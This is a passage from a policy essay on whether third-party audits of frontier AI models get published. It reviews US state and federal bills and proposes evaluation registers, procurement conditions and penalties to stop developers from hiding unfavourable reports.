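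California and New York require less. Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), so there may be no outside findings to publish. California's newer law, *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), creates a state designation for qualified verifiers. Each must send the state a yearly report on its methods and on any changes to its governance or funding that affect its independence. The law does not require verifiers to report audit results or developers to hire a verifier. CIO Dive reports that a companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors. The registry will help customers find an auditor but will not list audits.

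According to MINT Research's account, AVERI notes that in Europe, developers that sign the Code of Practice must give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time. This would help evaluators reach findings, but their contracts could still forbid them from publishing.

Congress has made little progress on AI legislation. Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The original FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, included independent audits (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Lori Trahan, one of its cosponsors, has since revised it. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act released an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping,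 Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and then a discussion draft.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that both bills, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would have a new regulator in the Commerce Department set up evaluations of advanced AI. None would override stronger state laws, so the Illinois publication duty could survive. Hashim and colleagues also report that a White House task force has given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Hiring an auditor does not settle who may publish the findings, so the contracts that developers sign this month could matter a great deal.

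### Enforcement without a journal or market approval

Trial registration spread quickly after leading journals made it a condition of publication. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) proposes that AI conferences and journals also encourage or require registration, or at least make authors explain why they did not register. This could improve academic research, but it would not apply to an evaluator that publishes on its own website or a developer that wants no publication at all.

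Evaluators could start a register themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum could require members to register every evaluation when they first receive access, and to refuse contracts that forbid registration. So few organisations do this work that a simple public list would be enough at first. The list would miss evaluators outside the forum.

Governments could close part of that gap through purchasing. Brundage and colleagues recommend writing audit requirements into public procurement, especially for health and defence. A purchasing department could also ask for the register's full list of a product's evaluations and an explanation for each missing report. Otherwise the developer could supply only its best report.

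Under California's SB 813, a court hearing a claim that an AI system caused harm can consider that the developer had an audit. In Connecticut, according to Kalkar and colleagues, a pilot scheme can give verified companies supporting evidence for civil cases. A state could limit such benefits to audits that the auditor registered before starting, so that a developer could not commission several and show the court only the best. California has until 2028 to write its criteria for designating verifiers, and it could make registration one of them. Since hiring a verifier is voluntary, this would work only if developers valued the designation.

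Illinois relies on penalties. The attorney general can sue a developer that fails to have an audit or publish the report, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company just above the law's revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. That may not deter a developer with a damaging report to hide, but a modest fine that the state collects would deter more than the large fines that the FDA has hardly ever pursued. The attorney general would also find overdue reports much more easily than the FDA does, because there are only a handful of developers to watch.

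The MONITOR Act would require developers to get permission before releasing an advanced model, a form of market approval that AI now lacks. The regulator could then require each application to list every outside evaluation. If the regulator also opened its files, researchers could look for missing reports, as Erick Turner did with the FDA's antidepressant reviews. In Illinois, by contrast, freedom-of-information requests do not cover any unredacted audit report that the state receives.
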